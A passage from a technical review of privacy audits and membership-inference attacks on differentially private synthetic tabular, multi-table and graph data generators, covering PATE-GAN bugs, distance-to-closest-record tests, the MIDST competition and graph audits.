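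PATE-GAN has an even worse record. It divides the real data among several "teacher" models, which vote on whether a row looks real. A "student" model learns from the noisy votes, and the generator learns only from the student. One person should affect only one teacher and therefore at most one vote. *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) examined six public implementations, three of them by some of the original authors. At a stated ε of 1, all six had a measured ε well above 1, even on a real medical dataset and with an attacker who saw only the synthetic data.

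Ganev and colleagues found 19 privacy violations in the code. Two implementations had no teachers, and two others failed to give each teacher a separate part of the data. One implementation used the wrong Python operator for exponentiation, which made δ wrong. By February 2025, eight months after they reported the problems, nobody had fixed any of them.

One privacy violation also made PATE-GAN look more accurate. The original code took as input the exact share of each label in the real data, which the stated ε does not cover. PATE-GAN's advantage over random guessing in prediction tests was on average 25% smaller than published without these shares, and 3% smaller with them.

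Across both audits, 11 of 12 implementations exceeded their stated ε in at least one setting. Ten of the 11 had a coding error that weakened privacy. The exception was SmartNoise's PATE-GAN, whose only listed error makes it overestimate the ε it has used. Ganev and colleagues suspect that the theory may be wrong in this case, because PATE-GAN differs from the method whose privacy analysis it uses.

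Code or preprocessing therefore explains most of the excess leakage in these audits. The researchers chose popular open-source code and knew of some bugs beforehand, so the sample is not random and the 90% failure rate cannot be generalized to all private generators. Still, it would be unwise to trust a stated ε without checking the code, and relational generators have more code to check.

### Why closest-record distances cannot replace an audit

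The closeness tests that many vendors use are much easier to run than an audit. A popular one, distance to closest record, measures how far each synthetic row is from the most similar row in the training data. It takes a low percentile of these distances, typically the 5th, and compares it with the same percentile for real rows held out of training. The synthetic data pass if they are no closer to the training data than the held-out rows are.

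In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) generated more than 10,000 datasets with three older generators and three data sources. In seven of the nine combinations, every dataset passed the distance-to-closest-record (DCR) test. In one of these seven, they attacked each of 1,000 training records and reached an AUC of at least 80% for 54 of them and at least 60% for 200. Attacks also succeeded against newer diffusion models whose output had passed the test. They state no ε for any of these generators, so the results are evidence about the test and not about differential privacy.

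Only one person in a US census dataset had the Netherlands as their native country. Somebody from the Netherlands appeared in 92% of the synthetic datasets when that person was in the training data, and in none when the person was left out. If there were 500 datasets of each kind, the audit formula gives an ε of at least 4.8. Every dataset still passed the test, which missed the leak because the synthetic people from the Netherlands differed from the real person in their other columns.

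A distance gives a revealing column no more weight than the others. More fundamentally, the test uses a single output, so no choice of percentile lets it compare outputs with and without a person's data, as an audit does. Yao and colleagues tried every threshold up to the 10th percentile in one of their set-ups, and all the datasets still passed.

Attacks based on distance also perform poorly even when an auditor compares outputs with and without the target. In the audit by Annamalai and colleagues, an attack based on matching combinations of the target's values found violations in 16 of 24 experiments, while an attack based on the closest record found them in only seven. In the nine experiments the closest-record attack missed, its AUC was close to 50%, while the matching attack's was at least 95%.

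Researchers still use closest-distance attacks to justify releasing synthetic data. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) describes synthetic health data generated by AIM with an ε of 10, and concludes that the data resist membership attacks. This conclusion rests on a closest-distance attack against eight records, using one trained generator per dataset. The data may well be safe, but such a weak attack on so few people is poor evidence of that.

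Two evaluations from 2026 use more informative tests that avoid retraining the generator for every target. *CoRTeC* (2026) introduces a private generator and tests it with four kinds of attack on up to 3,000 members and 3,000 non-members. It also checks that the attacks can detect a deliberate leak by running them on real training rows presented as synthetic data. Testing this many people can reveal widespread leakage, but averaging the results can still hide one person who is badly exposed.

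*Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026) compares the rare features that the synthetic data share with the training data to those they share with unseen data. If 50 rare features match the training data and 48 match an unseen set of the same size, most of the matches are probably coincidences. This kind of check could catch the person from the Netherlands if it treats native country as a feature.

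## Membership attacks on multi-table and graph generators

Attacks on single-table generators test whether one row was in the training data. For linked data, it is more important to test whether a person and all their rows were in it. Researchers have only recently begun to test this, mostly on generators with no privacy guarantee.

### The MIDST competition

The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI institute, organised the first large test of attacks on a multi-table generator as a competition for the SaTML security conference in 2025. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. The data came from Berka, a set of eight linked tables from a Czech bank with over 5,300 clients and about a million transactions. Two tracks used the single-table diffusion models TabDDPM and TabSyn, and two used ClavaDDPM, which also learned from the linked tables. Participants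 received the trained models and their synthetic data in the white-box tracks, but only the synthetic data in the black-box tracks.

The organisers trained each model on 20,000 transactions. For 30 models of each type, they revealed the training rows so that participants could develop their attacks. They based the final ranking on 20 other models, for which participants rated how likely each test row was to be a member. Half the test rows were members. The score was the TPR at an FPR of 10%, so random guessing would score 10%.

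| Track | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, single table | 46% | 39% |
| White-box, multi-table | 35% | About the same as guessing |
| Black-box, single table | 25% | 22% |
| Black-box, multi-table | 23% | 20% |

A false positive rate of 10% is lenient. At that rate, about 30% of the rows flagged by the winning attack in the black-box multi-table track were false alarms.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), a team from Carnegie Mellon University, won all four tracks with the attack described in *Winning the MIDST Challenge*. The attack works because a diffusion model learns by removing noise from its training rows, so it tends to make smaller errors on those rows than on new ones. For ClavaDDPM, the attack adds 500 noise patterns to a transaction at each of seven noise levels and records the model's 3,500 errors. A small neural network, trained on the models with known members,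 turns these errors into a membership score. In the black-box tracks, the team first trained its own diffusion model on the synthetic data and measured that model's errors.

The winners used only the transactions table, according to *Finding Connections*. Attacks that used the other tables often did worse, which surprised Shafieinejad and colleagues because an attacker can always ignore extra tables. Part of the drop from 46% to 35% in the white-box tracks may have occurred because Wu and colleagues trained their attack network on 800 rows per ClavaDDPM model, compared with 6,000 per TabDDPM model.

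All the test rows were transactions, even in the multi-table tracks, so the competition measured row-level membership. Berka has about 200 transactions per client. If the organisers drew the 20,000 training rows at random, a typical client had about four of them, and most "non-member" transactions belonged to clients who were in the training data. The scores therefore don't measure how well an attacker could tell whether a client was in the database.

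### How related tables can help an attacker

*FERMI* (Mahyar, Shafieinejad and colleagues, 2026) later introduced an attack that uses the linked tables. The attacker has linked records about other people but only a single row about the target. The attacker trains some diffusion models on the target's table alone and others on that table joined to related tables, then trains a neural network to predict a row's errors under the joined-table model from its errors under the single-table model. A classifier uses these predictions to classify the row as a member or non-member.

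Against TabDDPM, with one related table, FERMI raised the true positive rate at a 10% false positive rate from 64% to 72% on California census data and from 39% to 50% on Berka. A black-box version raised it from 35% to 42% on the census data. FERMI has the same information as the single-table attack when it attacks a row, so the linked tables must have helped it learn a better decision rule.

Mahyar and colleagues also attacked models trained directly on joined tables, and the TPR reached 99% on the census data and 77% on Berka. These are different generators, so the increase does not show how much extra tables help an attacker against the same generator. It suggests that joining tables before training makes a diffusion model memorise more about each row. The attack performed close to guessing throughout on TabSyn, which compresses rows before it models them, but it was not designed for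 models of that type.

### How MT-MIA attacks a whole entity

In *Finding Connections*, Ward, Wang and Cheng test membership for entire entities. Their attack, MT-MIA, needs only the synthetic database, its schema and the target's real rows. For the shop, it would work as follows:

1. Turn the synthetic database into its relational entity graph, in which each customer and their orders form a connected subgraph.
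2. Pass information along the edges with a graph neural network. The network summarises the customer's own row in one list of numbers and the orders in another, then combines the two. It learns how much weight to give the orders.
3. Train the network to reconstruct the customer's columns and the sum of the orders' columns from the combined list. This uses only synthetic data and needs no examples of known members.
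4. Run the target's real rows through the trained network.
5. Measure the distance from the target's list to the nearest synthetic customer's list. The shorter the distance, the more likely the target was in the real data.

If z(h) is the combined list for an entity h, the score of a target h* is

$$f(h^*) = -\min_{h \,\in\, \text{synthetic}} \lVert z(h^*) - z(h) \rVert.$$

The paper first demonstrates the attack on artificial data in which every member has 100 transactions and every non-member has one. MT-MIA separates them with an AUC of 0.999, while attacks on single tables do no better than guessing. However, members and non-members here come from different populations, so the attack could succeed even against a generator with a very small ε, as in the tests by Humphries and colleagues. The example shows that MT-MIA can detect patterns across tables, but it is not evidence that a generator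 has leaked anyone's membership.

### Results for three relational generators

The main experiments avoid this problem by drawing members and non-members from the same data. Ward and colleagues trained ClavaDDPM, RelDiff and RealTabFormer on 1,000 entities from each of three datasets and held out another 1,000 as non-members. The entities were households with their members (California), airline customers with their flight activity (Airlines) and Airbnb users with their browsing sessions (Airbnb). They trained each generator three times on the same entities and averaged the results.

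The table compares MT-MIA with the best of three single-table attacks on the entity's main row, such as the household's row. The best attack was chosen separately for each measure, which slightly favours the single-table attacks.

| Generator and data | AUC, single-table | AUC, MT-MIA | TPR at FPR 0.001, single-table | TPR at FPR 0.001, MT-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClavaDDPM, California | 0.79 | 0.69 | 1% | 9% |
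| ClavaDDPM, Airbnb | 0.79 | 0.80 | 1% | 1% |
| ClavaDDPM, Airlines | 0.69 | 0.66 | 8% | 21% |
| RelDiff, California | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1% | 17% |
| RelDiff, Airbnb | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0% | 3% |
| RelDiff, Airlines | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0% | 0% |
| RealTabFormer, California | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0% | 0% |
| RealTabFormer, Airbnb | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1% | 0% |
| RealTabFormer, Airlines | 0.54 | 0.51 | 2% | 1% |

The single-table attacks have the higher AUC in six of the nine cases, so they are usually better at ranking members above non-members. MT-MIA is better at identifying a small group of members with few false alarms, at least for ClavaDDPM and RelDiff. This ability matters more for privacy, but some of the gains are uncertain. For example, the 9% for ClavaDDPM on California has a standard deviation of eight percentage points across the three runs.

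RealTabFormer's low leakage is not a clear advantage, because its synthetic data were much less accurate. On Airlines, it scored 0.06 out of 1 for reproducing the number of activity rows per customer, while the other two generators scored at least 0.99.

The source of the leakage also depended on the dataset. In the best ClavaDDPM run on California, an attack that used only the summary of the household's members had a TPR of 28% at an FPR of 0.001, compared with 5% for the combined summary. On Airlines, the summary of the customer's own row worked best, with a TPR of 37%. An outside attacker wouldn't know which summary to use, but a data owner could test both before release.

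### From one false positive to a bound on ε

MT-MIA's result for RelDiff on California is uncertain evidence of a large ε. The attack has a TPR of 17% at an FPR of 0.001, a ratio of 170, and ln 170 is about 5.1. But with 1,000 non-members, that FPR corresponds to a single false positive. If the attack had flagged two or three non-members by chance, the ratio would have been much smaller.

The Clopper-Pearson method, as used in audits, allows for this. One false positive in 1,000 is compatible with a true FPR of up to 0.56%, and 170 detections in 1,000 are compatible with a true TPR as low as 14.7%. With joint confidence of 95%, the bound is

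$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{0.147}{0.0056} \approx 3.3.$$

The supported ratio is therefore about 26 instead of 170.

Even this bound is only a rough guide. The threshold was chosen to give an FPR of 0.001 on the same entities used to measure the TPR, whereas a proper audit would set it on separate data. The test results in each run are also not independent, because they all depend on one trained model. Pooling the three runs would not solve this problem, because they used the same households.

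The leakage is still substantial. If a generator had a household-level ε of 1 and a negligible δ, an attack with an FPR of 0.56% could have a TPR of at most 1.5%. But none of the three generators offers a formal guarantee, so the study shows that relational generators can leak membership but does not test whether ε predicts how much.

### When one exposed row exposes the whole entity

Ward and colleagues also prove that exposing one row can expose an entire entity, so an entity's membership is only as private as its most exposed row. Suppose the shop trains a generator on some customers and all of their orders, and holds out the other customers. If an attacker learns that order 103 was in the training data and knows that it belongs to Customer 1, the attacker can infer that Customer 1 and all their other orders were in it too.

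A single-table attack on the activity rows had a true positive rate of 0% at a false positive rate of 0.1% when ClavaDDPM generated the synthetic data from the Airlines dataset. MT-MIA, which infers the membership of those rows from the whole entity, reached 12%.

The proof assumes that entities share no rows and that no links connect the training data to the held-out data. Friendships break this assumption. In the shop's small database, they connect all four customers, so the whole database is one connected subgraph. A shared product table has a similar effect, because a product that a member bought may also appear in a non-member's orders. Finding that product in the training data would not reveal which of the two customers was there. The proof also fails if the shop trains on a random sample of orders, since a customer's orders could then be in both the training data and the held-out data.

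Even where the assumption holds, the proof implies only that the attacker learns that the other rows were in the data, not what those rows contain.

### No audit of PrivLava or PrivPetal

There seems to be no published audit of PrivLava, PrivPetal or the link-learning method of Alim and colleagues. Mahyar and colleagues discuss only MIDST and *Finding Connections* in their review of earlier attacks on multi-table generators. *Finding Connections* lists generators with user-level differential privacy as a goal for future work, although PrivLava and PrivPetal already offer this kind of guarantee in theory.

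An audit of these generators would have to use the neighbouring databases that each guarantee covers. For PrivLava and PrivPetal, that means running the generator thousands of times with and without one household and all its members. A household at the contribution bound would be a good target because the noise is scaled to hide that much data. The audit should also include the step that chooses the bound, since PrivLava's experiments took it from the real data. For Alim and colleagues' method, the auditor would change one record and its links but keep the number of links the same. A second test could change the number of links to measure what leaks outside the guarantee.

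Audits of this kind are much harder for large neural generators. Ward and colleagues report that one training run of RelDiff took 48 hours on a high-end graphics processor, so an audit with 1,000 runs on each of two databases would take about 11 years on that processor. For a private version of such a generator, a data owner would probably have to rely on weaker tests with many target entities per run and a careful check of the proof and code.

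### Attacks on graph generators without a guarantee

Graph generators without a privacy guarantee can also reveal which graphs they were trained on. *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attacks models that learn from many separate graphs, such as molecules or small social networks. Its membership attack had an AUC of up to 0.999, and up to 0.895 when the attacker developed it on a different dataset.

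Another of their attacks reconstructs training graphs. It pairs each generated graph with the other generated graph most similar to it and keeps the edges that the two share. In the best case, this recovered 36% of the training graphs exactly.

These attacks target whole graphs. If each graph describes one patient, this is entity-level membership. But the results don't show how easily an attacker could detect one person in a single large network. The membership attack also requires more access than a published dataset provides, because the attacker submits graphs to the model and studies what it generates.

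### Edge-level audits at different values of ε

*Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (Fatima, Limnios and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how leakage changes with ε. It audits randomised response, which reports each possible edge truthfully or falsely at random, and PrivGraph, which rebuilds a graph from noisy communities and degrees. The audits used a karate club network with 34 members and 78 friendships, and an email network with 101 people and 745 links.

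For each of 30 edges per network, the study generated 10,000 synthetic graphs with the edge in the real data and 10,000 without it. It used 80% of these graphs to develop the attacks and the rest to measure leakage. The simplest attack checks whether the edge appears in the synthetic graph. The table shows the average lower bound on ε from this attack.

| Stated ε | Randomised response, karate club | PrivGraph, karate club | PrivGraph, email network |
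|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.59 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 15 | 6.30 | 0.41 | 0 |

For randomised response, measured leakage matches ε almost exactly up to the audit's limit. With 2,000 test graphs of each kind, that limit is about 6.3, even for a perfect attack. For PrivGraph, measured leakage on the karate club graph also rises with ε but stays far below ε, and the attacks detected no leakage on the email network. The same ε can therefore give very different measured leakage, as it does for single tables.

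PrivGraph's output may contain little information about individual edges. On the karate club graph, the output's similarity to the real graph rose only from 0.69 to 0.71 as ε increased from 1 to 15, on a scale where identical graphs score 1. But a stronger attack might find more leakage, and an untested edge could be more exposed than the 30 in the sample.

Fatima and colleagues also deleted the target edge from the synthetic graphs and looked for traces of it in the surrounding network. They found almost none for randomised response, because it treats every edge separately. For PrivGraph on the karate club graph, an attack using a graph neural network gave an average bound of 0.19 at ε = 5, compared with 0.07 for an attack using standard measures such as the number of shared friends. An attacker who only checks whether an edge appears can therefore miss some leakage.

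### Why link prediction can be a poor test

In *Practical Aspects of Releasing Differentially Private Graphs*, D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere (2026) used a different test on several edge-level generators. They trained an attack to predict real friendships from synthetic versions of a Facebook network with 4,039 people and 88,234 edges. The attack was about 60% accurate for every generator, whether ε was 1, 3 or 9. They attribute this mainly to dependence between edges.

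That explanation is plausible, but the attack also seems too weak to show the effect of ε. One of the generators was TmF, which by the earlier calculation should keep over 90% of this network's edges at ε = 9 and add very few false ones. Someone who just checked whether two people were linked in the synthetic graph should then be right about 95% of the time on an equal mix of friends and non-friends, but the attack stayed near 60%.

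The result at ε = 1 is also consistent with the guarantee. If δ is negligible, an edge-level ε of 1 allows an attack to reach up to 73% accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members, even when edges are independent.

*Towards Plausible Graph Anonymization* (2017) reports that an attacker can identify many of the fake edges that noise adds to graphs released with ε between 10 and 100. Removing these edges makes the graph more similar to the original. This is post-processing, so it doesn't violate the privacy guarantee, although the paper treats it as a violation. The attack does show that a capable attacker can remove some of the noise, so a graph may hide less than it appears to.

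### From one friendship to a whole person

These edge-level tests do not measure how well an attacker could detect all of a person's friendships, and no experiment seems to compare edge-level and node-level guarantees under the same attack. For randomised response, however, the difference is easy to calculate.

Suppose a customer has ten friends, and an attacker wants to know whether the real network contains all ten friendships or none of them. At an edge-level ε of 1, each real friendship appears in the output with probability 73%, and each absent one with probability 27%. The attacker counts how many of the ten appear and answers "all ten" if there are at least eight. The TPR is

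$$\sum_{j=8}^{10}\binom{10}{j}(0.731)^j(0.269)^{10-j} \approx 47\%,$$

and swapping the two probabilities gives an FPR of about 0.07%. For a single friendship, the same ε limits the TPR to 0.2% at that FPR. An audit of single edges would correctly find an ε of about 1, yet the attacker could detect this customer's group of friendships almost half the time with very few false alarms.

### The audit of PrivDPR

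Node-level privacy is supposed to prevent such attacks. In *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (2026), D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere tested whether PrivDPR, which generates graphs from privately trained lists of numbers, meets its stated node-level guarantee. They adapted the usual audit procedure to graphs. The two neighbouring graphs in an audit differ by one person, and the auditor has to consider that person's position because a generator may hide someone with one friend much better than someone at the centre of the network. No single statistic captures every difference between two graphs, so the researchers calculated a separate bound on ε for each of several statistics, such as degrees, distances and counts of small patterns.

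D'Silva and colleagues found a lower bound on ε above the stated value for every pair of graphs they tested. The first pair was a trivial special case, but the violations persisted when they required the graphs to be non-empty and connected, and when they used real networks. The released code therefore does not provide the stated guarantee. Some statistics did not reveal the violation, so an audit based on a single statistic could have wrongly suggested that the code was safe.

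This result fits the earlier doubts about PrivDPR's proof and about how much its output reveals despite the stated noise. The audit examines only outputs, so it doesn't show whether the fault is in the proof, the code or both. Until someone finds and fixes the cause, PrivDPR's published results should not count as evidence of what accuracy is possible with node-level privacy at the stated ε.
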